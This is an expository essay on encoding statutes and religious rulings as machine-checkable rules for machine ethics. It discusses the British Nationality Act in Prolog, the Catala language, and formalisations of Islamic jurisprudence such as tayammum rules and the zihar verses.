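# Encoding legal and religious rulings in a machine-checkable database as a basis for machine ethics

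## What the proposal is and what it would have to establish

Machine ethics is the study of how to build automated systems whose conduct meets a moral standard. Researchers must first choose that standard, and they have tried several. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of such systems, cites a 2005 design for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism (the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being) and a 2001 sketch of a virtue ethic for software agents. Another proposal takes the standard from law or religion. Scholars and programmers would translate the rulings of an established tradition into a formal language and link each translated rule to its source text by a chain of reasoning that a computer can check. Machines would consult the resulting database when deciding what to do.

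Groups with rather different aims have proposed parts of this idea. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) treats robot ethics as a matter of writing formal rules for agents' behaviour, so that a program can test, for instance, whether a large set of norms contradicts itself. *Reasonable Machines* (2020), a research manifesto, calls for a governance component inside autonomous systems that would draw on encoded legal and ethical codes and give users reasons for the system's actions. The most recent version, *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (Abdelwahab, 2026), concerns Islamic law and requires every ruling to be formally derived from an explicit rule.

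A ruling is a decision by a court, jurist or religious authority on what people must, may or must not do in a kind of case. A judgment is a court's decision in a dispute. A fatwa is a Muslim jurist's answer to a question of Islamic law, and a responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law. The proposal also covers statutes, which are general rules that a legislature enacts before any particular case arises. A database with only the verdicts "must" and "must not" could not fully record some rulings. *The Algorithm of Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh) with Validation of an Entscheidungsproblem* (Abdelwahab, Daghbouche and Shannan, 2014), for example, quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun's definition of fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, which sorts acts into required, sinful, recommended, disapproved and neutral.

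### Rules, derivations and checkers

A formal language is a notation, such as that of arithmetic, with a fixed vocabulary and a grammar precise enough for a mechanical procedure to determine which strings of symbols are sentences. Legal rules are often written as Horn rules, which have the form "if all these conditions hold, this conclusion holds". A Horn rule may have any number of conditions but only one conclusion. "If the lender asks for the thing, the borrower must return it" fits this form. "The borrower must return the thing or pay for it" does not, because its conclusion offers an alternative.

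The restriction makes the rules easy to run. A program finds facts that match a rule's conditions, adds the rule's conclusion to its stock of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the rules can refer only to a fixed list of people and things, the program can add only finitely many facts, so it must eventually stop. Abdelwahab uses Horn rules of this limited kind.

A derivation is a sequence of explicit steps from premises to a conclusion, each allowed by a stated rule, and a proof checker is a program that checks that every step is valid. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, sharply distinguishes checking a derivation from finding one. Finding one may take elaborate software that searches and guesses, but the checker only goes through the finished steps one by one, so it can be small. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*,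 the core of HOL Light, a proof-checking program for mathematics, implements the axioms and rules of inference in fewer than 500 lines of code, few enough for a person to go through by hand.

Critics objected in 1979 that people could accept machine-checked proofs only on blind faith. Pollack answers that a doubter can read the checker, or run the same derivation through a second checker that somebody else wrote. This answer seems to me to apply to any subject, to a derivation about bicycles as well as to one about prime numbers.

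### A sample entry

The table shows one complete entry for an invented rule from an invented town code.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source passage | Article 12: "Whoever has borrowed a thing shall give it back when the lender asks for it." |
| Issuing authority | The town council |
| Date | In force from 1 March 1950 |
| Interpretive premises | P1: "Whoever … shall" lays a duty on every person who fits the description. P2: A "when" clause states a condition of the duty. |
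| Formal rule | must_return(B, T, L) if lent(L, T, B) and asks_back(L, T, B) |
| Derivation, step 1 | Article 12 has the form "whoever C shall A when D", where C is "L lent T to B", A is "B returns T to L" and D is "L asks B for T" (transcription of the text) |
| Derivation, step 2 | Everyone who fits C has a duty to do A when D (from step 1 and P1) |
| Derivation, step 3 | If C and D both hold, B has a duty to do A (from step 2 and P2) |
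| Derivation, step 4 | The formal rule (step 3 in the notation of the database) |

L, T and B stand for any lender, thing and borrower. An interpretive premise is a principle for reading texts that the derivation needs but the text does not state. For example, Article 12 does not state that "shall" expresses a duty rather than a prediction, so the entry has to include that premise.

Now suppose that Anna lent Ben her bicycle and wants it back. Somebody enters two facts, lent(anna, bicycle, ben) and asks_back(anna, bicycle, ben). The program puts the names in place of the letters, finds both conditions satisfied, and adds must_return(ben, bicycle, anna). A machine that acts on this verdict relies on four claims:

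1. The encoding is faithful to the text of Article 12.
2. The conclusion follows from the encoding.
3. The facts of the case fit the terms of the rule.
4. The ruling deserves to be followed.

A proof checker certifies only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Pollack points out that in mathematics, a machine can check whether something is a derivation in a given system, but whether the formal statement means what its author claims is an informal question, because the author's claim is in ordinary language.

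A small slip shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the person who encodes Article 12 uses a new letter, P, for whoever does the asking:

`must_return(B, T, P) if lent(L, T, B) and asks_back(P, T, B)`

Carl, a stranger, likes the bicycle and asks Ben for it. Because Anna lent it to Ben and Carl asked for it, the program derives must_return(ben, bicycle, carl). The checker correctly accepts the derivation, because the conclusion follows from that rule. The check doesn't depend on what the English-looking names mean, so if someone replaced "must_return" with "r17" throughout the database, every derivation would still pass.

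The link to the source text gives some protection here. If step 1 correctly records that the lender is the one who asks, no valid step leads from there to the rule containing P, and the checker rejects the entry. But if the mistake is already in step 1, the checker accepts everything that follows. Step 1 translates English into symbols, and no rule of logic justifies that translation. Errors of reading can therefore occur only in the transcription, the premises and the definitions of the terms. This helps because, as Pollack notes, a reader who trusts the checker can skip the rest of a proof. People who know the tradition still have to read those three parts of every entry.

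Abdelwahab and colleagues accept this limit, although they are optimistic about mechanising the deductive part of Islamic law. They write that analogical reasoning from a settled case to a new one preserves truth if it starts from true axioms, but that jurists may always debate whether those axioms were drawn correctly from the religious texts.

One solution would be to make the formal version the official one. Wolfram, in *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, recommends something like this for contracts, suggesting that people who want to be sure of what they are saying should write directly in a precise symbolic language. He aims for a meaning that a computer can work with, not the "true meaning" of an English sentence. The parties to a contract can agree to that, and a legislature could enact its next statute in code. It is hard to see how this could help with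 scripture, because believers want to know what the existing words mean.

Even a perfect encoding of a rule leaves open whether the facts fit it. Anna may have given Ben the bicycle and now regret it, or she may only have written "I could use a bike this weekend", in which case somebody has to decide whether that counts as asking. The program that encoded the British Nationality Act in the 1980s could leave such questions to its user. According to the research project COHUBICOL, the user would confirm whether a vague term such as "good character" applied.

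Finally, the verdict may be correct under Article 12 and still be a bad guide to action. In the classic case from Plato's *Republic*, a friend lends you his weapons, goes mad, and asks for them back. The text, the derivation and the facts are all in order, but most people would keep the weapons. If the tradition recognises an exception that the entry omits, the encoding is incomplete, but if it recognises none, the objection is to the law itself. The entry's fields for authority and date help a reader ask who made the rule and whether it is still in force, but they cannot show that Ben, let alone a robot, should obey a town council of 1950.

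### How the database differs from other uses of legal text

A searchable archive would give Ben the text of Article 12 and leave him to interpret it and reason from it. A chatbot that retrieves passages would find texts that resemble his question and use a language model, a program trained to continue text, to compose an answer from them. The answer may be right and may cite Article 12, but there are no steps between the passage and the answer that a checker could accept or reject.

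Developers can also train a model on legal text, which adjusts its parameters so that the law influences its output in general. If the council then repeals Article 12, the model has no entry for the developers to delete. With a database, they can remove that one rule, and the system can no longer derive the verdicts that depended on it.

The rule in the table is traceable, but it yields no answer in cases nobody has encoded, such as Anna's sister asking for the bicycle on Anna's behalf. The chatbot would answer, though its answer might be unreliable.

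### Forerunners

People hoped to settle legal questions by calculation long before computers existed. Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century Baghdad scholar whose name gave us the word "algorithm", wrote his *Algebra* for practical uses such as inheritance, lawsuits and trade. Its third and longest part consists of solved problems about legacies. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Al-Khwārizmī* (2008), these problems need only arithmetic or simple linear equations but considerable knowledge of Islamic inheritance law. Abdelwahab and colleagues call the book "first and foremost" a textbook of Islamic jurisprudence. That seems too strong, since the Dictionary describes it as elementary practical mathematics, but the space given to legacies does show that legal needs shaped the work.

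A simple problem of this type shows how law and algebra each contribute to the answer. A man's only heirs are three sons, and he wills a stranger as much as one son receives. If each share is x, then 4x = 1, and the stranger takes a quarter of the estate. Before anyone could write that equation, jurists had to settle that sons inherit equally and that a bequest of this size is allowed.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, wanted to extend calculation to every subject that depends on reasoning. In *The True Method*, an essay from about 1677, he asks why mathematicians make fewer lasting errors than other people, and answers that they can test their reasoning on symbols instead of things. For example, they can check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 without laying out 365 piles of stones. He argues that if we had equally exact symbols for all our thoughts, people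 could settle a dispute in morality or law by taking up a pen and saying, "Let us calculate, sir."

Couturat (2012) reports in *The Logic of Leibniz* that Leibniz trained as a lawyer, described jurisprudence as logic applied to moral questions, and told Thomas Hobbes in 1670 that he had been planning for four years to reduce Roman law to a few general principles. Leibniz called his proposed language a "judge of controversies" because a fallacy written in it would appear as an error of calculation.

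Leibniz also acknowledged that the method reaches only as far as one can reason from the information given. His own example shows this, since the multiplication would still check even if each pile really held 1,678 stones. He never completed the language, which he expected to be very difficult to create.

Working programs arrived in the 1980s with logic programming, in which the programmer writes rules and the computer draws the conclusions. In *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, Tiscornia (1995) names Imperial College London's 1985 formalisation of the British Nationality Act as the first and best-known project. Other projects followed, mostly European, including Esplex in Florence. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues observe in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that much statute law consists of attempts to define a legal relationship or concept more or less precisely.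 The Act suited logic programming because a definition of who counts as a citizen already looks much like a list of conditions with one conclusion.

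## Turning a statute into rules a computer can apply

The first subsection of the British Nationality Act 1981 makes a citizen of anyone "born in the United Kingdom after commencement" if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. Commencement was 1 January 1983. Sergot and colleagues turned the subsection into Horn rules and ran them in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of such rules. Their version reads almost like English. In the notation of the sample entry above, it comes to this:

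```
acquires_citizenship(X, D, s1_1) if born_in_uk(X) and born_on(X, D)
    and on_or_after(D, commencement) and has_qualifying_parent(X, D)

has_qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(Z, X) and citizen_on(Z, D)
has_qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(Z, X) and settled_on(Z, D)
```

X is the child, D is the date of birth, and Z is a parent. The Act's "or" becomes two rules because a Horn rule joins its conditions with "and". Under a further rule for later dates, X is a citizen on date E if X is alive on E, acquired citizenship on or before E, and has not lost it in between.

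Suppose Maya was born in Leeds on 12 June 1990 to Ruth, a Canadian settled in Britain. An official wants to know whether Maya was a British citizen on 1 September 2000. Prolog works backwards from the question. Maya was a citizen on that date if she had acquired citizenship, and she had acquired it if she was born in the United Kingdom, after the statute took effect, to a qualifying parent. The program prompts the user for any fact it cannot derive or look up. Ruth is not a British citizen, so the first rule about parents fails. The program then tries the second, which succeeds because Ruth is settled in Britain.

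The user can type "why" to see which rule prompted a question. After the verdict the user can type "how", and for Maya the program would print roughly this:

> Maya was a British citizen on 1 September 2000 by section 1.1, because
> 1. she was alive on that date;
> 2. she acquired British citizenship on 12 June 1990 by section 1.1;
> 3. 1 September 2000 is later than 12 June 1990;
> 4. she did not cease to be a citizen between those dates.

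Typing "how 2" brings up the rule and the facts behind the second line. A proof checker could check this kind of derivation, but the derivation starts from the rule, and only a section number connects the rule to the words of the Act. Sergot and colleagues accept that no rigorous method exists for justifying the rules. They compare the rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which people reach by trial and error.

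### Problems in encoding the Act

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The team estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules, and ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They tested the program on a limited number of real and invented people. This shows that encoding a statute is feasible, but gives little indication of how many mistakes this encoding contained.

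The team repeatedly had to revise earlier rules because of later sections. Sadri's first version of subsection (1) concluded only that X was a citizen. But subsection (3) gives some people who are not citizens under (1) or (2) a right to register, so the rules also had to record the date and the section. Another provision counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so a man can become a child's father under the Act years after the birth. The team therefore had to add a date to "parent" and revise every rule that used the word.

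Negation caused a subtler problem. Prolog treats "not P" as true whenever it fails to prove P. This works well for exceptions, since the general rule applies to anyone no exception covers. But it can fail for newborns found abandoned in the United Kingdom, whom subsection (2) treats as children of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If an encoder writes "the contrary" as "not has_qualifying_parent" and nobody knows who the parents are, the program finds no qualifying parent and takes the contrary as shown. It then refuses citizenship to a baby the subsection protects. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by counting the contrary as shown only when both parents are known and the user confirms that neither qualified.

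Under the foundling rule, the program also has to withdraw its earlier conclusion if the parents turn up later and neither qualifies. The team found no provision in the Act for that event.

Other clauses depend on what would have happened, for example whether a man would have become a citizen "but for his having died". The team wrote one set of rules for the living and a second set for the dead. They found this extremely tedious, and it meant writing out all the conditions that the drafters had used the phrase to avoid. A clause giving the Secretary of State discretion to read "twelve months" as "six years" also became two rules, the second with the extra condition that the Secretary of State so decides. This is reasonable for working out who is a citizen, but a machine with no Secretary of State to ask could not use the second rule.

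### Catala

Drafters usually put the general rule first and the exceptions later. In Prolog, the encoder adds a condition such as "and not prevented by section 11(2)" to the general rule, so a new exception may mean editing a rule that the legislature did not change. Catala, a language developed at the French research institute Inria, lets the encoder keep the exception where the legislature put it.

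Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, demonstrate the language on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home leave the profit out of their taxable income. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the untaxed profit at $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples. A Catala file contains the text of each paragraph with its code directly underneath. Slightly simplified, the code under the two paragraphs is:

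```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies
    consequence equals $500,000
```

This syntax is based on a version of default logic, in which conclusions hold unless something defeats them. Catala translates each quantity into an expression ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its value is the answer. If none applies, the result is c when j is true and empty when j is false. If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error.

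An invented library ordinance shows all four outcomes. A late book costs €1 a day, but children pay nothing, and a late book that somebody else has reserved costs €2 a day.

| Case | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, late book | None | €1 |
| Child, late book | Children | €0 |
| Child, late reserved book | Children; reserved books | Conflict error |
| Adult, book returned on time | None, and the general condition is false | Empty |

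The programmer must then check the ordinance. If it ranks the exceptions, the programmer can label one as an exception to the other, which removes the error. Merigoux and colleagues regard any remaining conflict as either a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law, and Catala has no way to choose between the exceptions when no text says which one applies. Stopping with an error seems right for a tax office, which can refer the case to a lawyer.

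Catala also handles some "would have" clauses more neatly than the Nationality Act program, which has duplicate rules for the dead. For couples who do not meet the conditions of (A), section 121 adds up the caps that each spouse would have had if they "had not been married". The Catala programmer writes one block of code for a single person and runs it once for each spouse. This approach depends on the law being clear about which fact to change.

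### What Catala's developers found in French law

French family benefits depend on the number and age of a household's children, its income, where it lives and who has custody. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the 27 articles that govern these benefits, together with various executive orders, in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared the results on some test cases with the government's public simulator and found no discrepancy. The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so they read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that OpenFisca applied the income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, although article L755-12 of the Social Security Code exempts them. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the code.

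*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) places this bug in the production software of the family-benefits agency, but the original paper locates it in OpenFisca. Comparing outputs had missed the bug, so the test cases presumably did not include an overseas family with one child. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that automatically generates test cases for Catala by running a program on one case and working out which inputs would send it down a different branch. Since the Catala program had a branch for L755-12, such a tool would probably have generated a test case with such a family.

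Encoders also have to make decisions that the text leaves open. Section 121 requires "2 years" of ownership and residence. The encoders took this as 730 days, following a Treasury regulation, and allowed the periods of ownership and residence to fall at different times. Date arithmetic can also be ambiguous, since a month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala's developers replaced an off-the-shelf date library, let encoders choose the rounding where the law specifies it, and added an analysis that checks whether rounding could change a result. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that legal analysis and interviews revealed many interpretive "micro-choices" of this kind for French housing benefits.

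A related French project, Mlang, started from existing software instead of the law. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how Mlang's developers reverse-engineered the tax administration's income-tax program so that the administration could replace its ageing tools. Mlang passed all 476 usable cases in the administration's private, lawyer-written tests for 2018. This is strong evidence that it computes what the tax office's lawyers expect, but the tests don't check whether those lawyers read the law correctly. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* criticizes the field in general on the same point. Its review of earlier work found no project that had graded encoded rules against independent records of real outcomes across successive versions of a law.

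By 2026 Catala had reached the trial stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, with the national family-benefits fund and the tax administration, but no production system. OCaml's *package catala* lists version 1.0.0 of the compiler, the program that turns Catala into ordinary software, and code.gouv.fr shows that developers were still changing the code in May 2026. Translating a statute by hand is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15 per cent of section 121. Researchers have begun to test language models as translators.

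### Why the code should mirror the text

Researchers call an encoding isomorphic if its parts correspond one to one with the parts of the source text. Sergot and colleagues wanted their rules to resemble the Act so that the rules would be easier to check and update. Bench-Capon and Coenen justify choosing legislation as the source text on the grounds that even officials who rarely open the statute, such as those who decided British social-security claims, work from materials ultimately based on it.

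The old French income-tax program shows what happens when code isn't matched to the articles of law it models. It ran to about 80,000 lines in a language the administration had invented. *Catala* (2022), a paper in French, quotes one expression from the published code and says nobody could tell which article it models without knowing what the programmer had in mind. When the legislature amends an article, whoever maintains such a program must first work out which lines to change.

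With Catala, the maintainer finds the amended paragraph and edits the code beneath it. If Congress raised the $250,000 cap to $300,000, the maintainer would change one line, and the calculation for spouses who each use the single person's cap would update automatically. But paragraph (A) substitutes the figure "$500,000" for "$250,000". If Congress forgot to amend (A) as well, (A) would refer to a figure that no longer appeared in the amended paragraph, while the code would go on returning $500,000. A court would probably reach the same result as the code, but the maintainer should notice that the code no longer matches the text.

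Matching the statute's layout does not keep every change local either. A section like the one on legitimacy alters the meaning of "parent" throughout the Nationality Act, so it affects many rules. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an outside assessment of the language, notes that courts can change how they interpret a provision, or how fundamental rights limit it, without altering a word of the statute. A maintainer who watches only for amendments would miss such a change.

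### Whether different people write the same rules

Two people can carefully encode the same statute, each following its text closely, and still produce different rules. Sergot and colleagues assumed that a foundling becomes a citizen on the day somebody finds it, because the date of birth is usually unknown. They acknowledged that the Act points to the date of birth instead and that they could easily have encoded it that way, as another encoder might well have done.

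*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-week experiment in which legally trained participants turned selected provisions of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 into executable code, and compares their approaches. It proposes a method that combines manual and automated checks on the code, and that separates technical validation from legal alignment, which is agreement with what the law means.

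The separation makes sense because encodings can differ without affecting the verdict. One person may write a single condition for "father or mother" where another writes two, and both programs will give the same verdict on every birth. But if they encode different dates for when a foundling becomes a citizen, the verdicts can differ. Running both programs on the same cases would reveal differences that change the verdict, but only a lawyer could say which version was right. Agreement between the programs would not prove much if both encoders had received the same training and made the same mistake.

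Lawyers therefore need some way to check the rules. Merigoux and colleagues tried showing the code to 18 law students with no programming experience. They gave the students the first paragraph of section 121 and its Catala version, in which they had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Two of those seven had spotted the bug. The researchers call this very encouraging for a two-hour introduction, but the other five were ready to certify code with a mistake in it.

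Lawyers don't have to read the code if software translates it back into prose. *Do Lawyers use Automated Reasoning?* (Libal, 2022) describes LegAi, an online editor that does this. The user selects a passage and marks it with templates such as "prohibition" and "exception". In the EU's data-protection regulation, for example, article 44 becomes a prohibition on sending personal data abroad unless certain conditions hold, and article 45 becomes an exception for countries that the European Commission considers safe. Software can convert the templates into Prolog. It also generates an English sentence from them and puts it beside the original, so that a lawyer who knows no logic can compare the two.

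This could catch the faulty lending rule from the previous section, in which Ben had to give Anna's bicycle to Carl because Carl asked for it. In English the rule would read, "If L lent T to B and P asks for T back, B must return T to P." Most people would see the problem at once. In LegAi, however, the generated sentence shows only the names of the terms. The reader has to hover over them to see which people they refer to, and so could miss the mistake about Carl. A generated sentence that closely resembles the original can also repeat its ambiguity, in which case the lawyer still won't know how the program will decide.

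Libal (2023), in *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning*, argues that a good check allows the lawyer who approves an encoding to be accountable for it. This is a demanding standard, and there is little evidence so far that reverse translation meets it. Libal reports favourable first impressions from a German data-protection consultancy, and in 2023 had planned but not yet run an experiment comparing LegAi with Catala and other tools.

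### Leith's objection

Philip Leith attacked the whole approach in his 1986 paper *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, he recalls that the paper grew out of corrections to his dissertation, which an examiner keen on Prolog had thought too dismissive. Alvey, the British government's computing research programme, heavily supported Prolog at the time. The argument became so heated that the journal distanced itself from the paper.

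Leith argued that clear legal rules that can be applied mechanically are a fiction. Legal sources support different interpretations and have unwritten exceptions, and judges adapt these sources as they decide cases. A programmer who writes a rule therefore fixes one reading of the law, and the program applies it as if it were the only one.

Sergot and colleagues aimed only to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning, and they chose an Act so new that it had no case law. Merigoux and colleagues likewise restrict Catala to areas such as taxes and benefits, where the law more or less describes a calculation. These limits answer part of the objection, but the examples of foundlings and housing benefits show that even such laws require choices.

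A better reply is that large administrations have to choose one reading of a statute anyway. Merigoux and colleagues found that in French agencies, lawyers write a specification in ordinary French and programmers turn it into code, often without consulting the statute. Programmers in one administration described spending hours on the telephone with lawyers clearing up ambiguities. The resulting software applies a single reading to millions of people, and hardly anyone can find out what that reading is. Catala at least puts the reading next to the text of the statute, where a lawyer can dispute it.

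Encoding a provision makes one reading of it visible, but COHUBICOL points out that the people who write the code usually lack the legal power to settle what the provision means, even if others come to rely on their version. A family that loses its benefits can still take the agency to court and argue for a different reading, but that argument may come too late if a machine acts on the encoded rule immediately.

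## Deriving religious rulings from their sources

No single court or legislature settles the meaning of the Qur'an for all Muslims, the way a court can settle which reading of a benefits statute applies. The main schools of Islamic law have disagreed for centuries about what some verses require. Jurists also often reach a ruling by combining several passages, using principles that the passages do not state.

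A checkable derivation from scripture must include the passages, the interpretive premises and the conclusion. Abdelwahab and colleagues give the example of a Qur'anic verse that commands believers to attend prayers regularly. Together with the premise that a command creates a duty, the verse implies that prayer is obligatory. Without that premise, the verse might only recommend prayer.

The premise can also imply too many duties. For example, a saying of the Prophet tells people to immerse a fly completely if it falls into their food. Jurists generally take this as advice, but the premise makes it a duty. The encoder would have to narrow the premise or record an exception.

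### Two rulings from the same verses

Abdelwahab and colleagues also discuss two verses about freeing slaves. Under Qur'an 4:92, someone who kills a believer by mistake must free a believing slave. Qur'an 58:3 concerns zihar, an oath by which a husband declares that his wife is as forbidden to him as his mother. If he wants to take back the oath, he must free a slave before the couple touch each other again. This verse doesn't say that the slave must be a believer.

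| | Carrying the qualification across | Leaving it where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 4:92 and 58:3 | 58:3 |
| Interpretive premise | If two verses demand the same act of atonement and one qualifies it, the qualification applies to both | An unqualified word covers everything it names, even if a verse about a different offence is narrower |
| Conclusion | The husband must free a believing slave | The husband may free any slave |
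| Formal rule | atones_zihar(M, S) if frees(M, S) and slave(S) and believer(S) | atones_zihar(M, S) if frees(M, S) and slave(S) |

The twelfth-century jurist Ibn Rushd, known in Europe as Averroes, explains the disagreement in his comparative manual *Bidayat al-Mujtahid*. The Maliki and Shafi'i schools require a believing slave, but the Hanafi school does not, because the two verses concern different offences. The prevailing view in the fourth Sunni school, the Hanbali, also requires a believer, although reports of its founder's opinion conflict. Abdelwahab and colleagues give only the stricter ruling and attribute it to jurists in general, so a database built from their account would omit the Hanafi view.

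A proof checker would accept derivations of two conflicting rulings about a man who breaks his oath of zihar and frees a Christian slave. Under the Hanafi rule he may return to his wife, but under the Shafi'i rule he has not yet atoned and must stay away from her.

Abdelwahab and colleagues justify the stricter ruling by pointing out that both acts are forbidden, but this reason is too broad to serve as a premise. The next verse, 58:4, allows a husband who can neither free a slave nor fast for two months to feed sixty poor people instead. Verse 4:92 allows the killer to fast but doesn't include the option of feeding the poor. If every detail carried over between forbidden acts, the killer would have that option too, which most jurists reject. The encoder therefore has to state which details carry over.

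### A premise that assumes its conclusion

Abdelwahab and colleagues write out in symbols a disputed argument about i'tikaf, a retreat in a mosque during the last days of Ramadan. Jurists agree that if someone vows to make a retreat and fast, the retreat is valid only with fasting. They disagree about people who have made no such vow. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, required them to fast too, but al-Shafi'i did not.

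Let R mean that someone makes a retreat, V that the person vowed it, and F that the person fasts. The main premise is then:

`((R and V → F) or (R and not V → F)) ↔ (R → F)`

The arrow means "if … then", and the double arrow means the two sides are either both true or both false. Since R and V → F is agreed, the left side is true, so R → F follows. The paper concludes that Abu Hanifa's view is correct by the rules of logic and that Shafi'i scholars need a valid argument to refute it.

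The derivation is valid, but the premise already contains the conclusion. In the propositional logic the paper uses, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Everybody has either made the vow or not, so one of the two conditions on the left is always false, which makes the left side always true. The premise is therefore equivalent to R → F. With prayer in place of fasting, the same premise would lead to the conclusion that a retreat requires constant prayer, although the argument starts from the agreed ruling that it does not.

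The mistake is in the translation from English into the formula. The paper describes fasting as essential "whether pledged or not", which means in both cases, so the formula should have "and" instead of "or". With "and", the premise is harmless, but the derivation then needs a ruling on retreats without a vow, which the jurists dispute.

### The first prototypes

The same paper describes prototypes for two parts of Shafi'i purification law. One covers wudu, the washing that prepares a Muslim for prayer. The other covers tayammum, in which a person who cannot use water wipes the face and hands with clean earth.

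The wudu program is a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. The user presses a button for each action: forming the intention, washing the face, washing the arms, wiping part of the head and washing the feet. The Shafi'i school requires this order, so the program can flag an error if the user washes the feet too early. A Hanafi version would have to accept other orders.

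For tayammum, the team listed terms for the person, the material, the reason and the method, and combined them into about 15 billion possible questions. The team then looked for patterns and wrote the rules by hand. A small program matched users' questions to those rules and explained the answers.

Abdelwahab and colleagues list eight negative rules, and for three of them they could not find a more general rule from which to derive them. They suggest that such gaps, if confirmed, would mean that the school's law lacks a reason for some of its rulings. That doesn't follow, because a ruling can have a source even if no more general rule covers it. For example, one of the three says that sprinkling water is not enough to remove a baby girl's urine, and jurists base this on a reported saying of the Prophet.

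### Extracting rules from a table

*Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Ṣabr wa al-Taqsim* (Abdelwahab, 2026) replaces the manual search for patterns with an algorithm. The algorithm is named after al-Ṣabr wa al-Taqsim, a classical method of listing the possible causes of a ruling and eliminating the wrong ones. A jurist might ask whether wine is forbidden because it is red, because it comes from grapes or because it intoxicates. If only intoxication remains, the jurist can extend the ban to other intoxicating drinks.

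The algorithm works on a closed chapter, a part of the law with a fixed list of every concept that could affect a ruling. Each concept becomes a yes-or-no question. A table of n questions has 2ⁿ rows, one for each combination of answers, and jurists enter a ruling in every row.

Four questions about tayammum are enough to show how this works: whether the person is ritually impure, whether clean earth is available, whether water is available, and whether the person is ill. Abdelwahab's own table includes a fifth question, whether the time for prayer has begun, and has any "valid excuse" in place of illness.

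Suppose the jurists permit tayammum for someone who is impure and has earth, and who either has no water or is ill. Only the four rows with an impure person and available earth matter, since the other twelve all forbid it:

| Water available | Ill | Tayammum |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Permitted |
| No | Yes | Permitted |
| Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Yes | No | Not permitted |

Three of the 16 rows permit tayammum. The algorithm goes through every partial description of a case. Each of the four questions can be answered yes or no, or left unanswered, which makes 3⁴ = 81 descriptions. The algorithm keeps a description as a rule if all the rows that match it have the same ruling.

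"Impure, earth available" matches all four rows in the table above, and their rulings differ, so it isn't a rule. "Impure, earth available, no water" matches two rows that both permit tayammum, so it is. Adding "ill" gives another valid rule, but a needlessly long one, and the algorithm discards it. Two permitting rules remain:

1. Impure, earth available, no water.
2. Impure, earth available, ill.

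Three forbidding rules also remain: the person is not impure; no earth is available; water is available and the person is not ill.

The algorithm then takes out what the permitting rules have in common. Impurity and available earth are the shared conditions, and "no water" and "ill" are the alternative causes. In general, if S stands for the shared conditions and I₁ to Iₘ for what is left of each permitting rule, the ruling h is:

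h = S ∧ (I₁ ∨ I₂ ∨ … ∨ Iₘ)

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The proof factors out S, much as one rewrites ab + ac as a(b + c). Abdelwahab calls the results "candidate" causes because only a jurist can judge whether they fit the purposes of the law. He also notes that the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard way to simplify logical formulas since the 1950s, would find the same minimal rules.

The proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker could not run. The same is true of the proofs in Abdelwahab's *Theoretical Foundations* that deduction always terminates and that the parser runs in linear time.

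### What the table assumes

Every row needs a ruling before extraction can start, so the algorithm compresses rulings that jurists have already made rather than deriving them from scripture.

Qur'an 5:6 says, roughly, that people who are ill or travelling, or who have come from the privy or touched women, and who find no water, should wipe their faces and hands with clean earth, a practice called tayammum. According to Ibn Rushd, most jurists held that an ill person may do this even when water is available. They understood "ill" to mean too ill to use water, and applied "find no water" to the traveller. The early Meccan jurist Ata ibn Abi Rabah applied it to both, and refused tayammum to an ill person who had water.

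This disagreement affects one row of the table. If the jurists enter the majority view, the algorithm returns the two causes above. If they enter Ata's view, illness no longer counts as a cause, and the only permitting rule left requires that the person is impure, has earth available and has no water. Someone has to choose between these readings of the verse before the algorithm runs.

Another limit appears in Ata's table, which has only one permitting rule. Everything in that rule therefore counts as a shared condition, and nothing is left to be the cause. Abdelwahab acknowledges that in such cases a jurist has to identify the cause using knowledge that the table does not contain.

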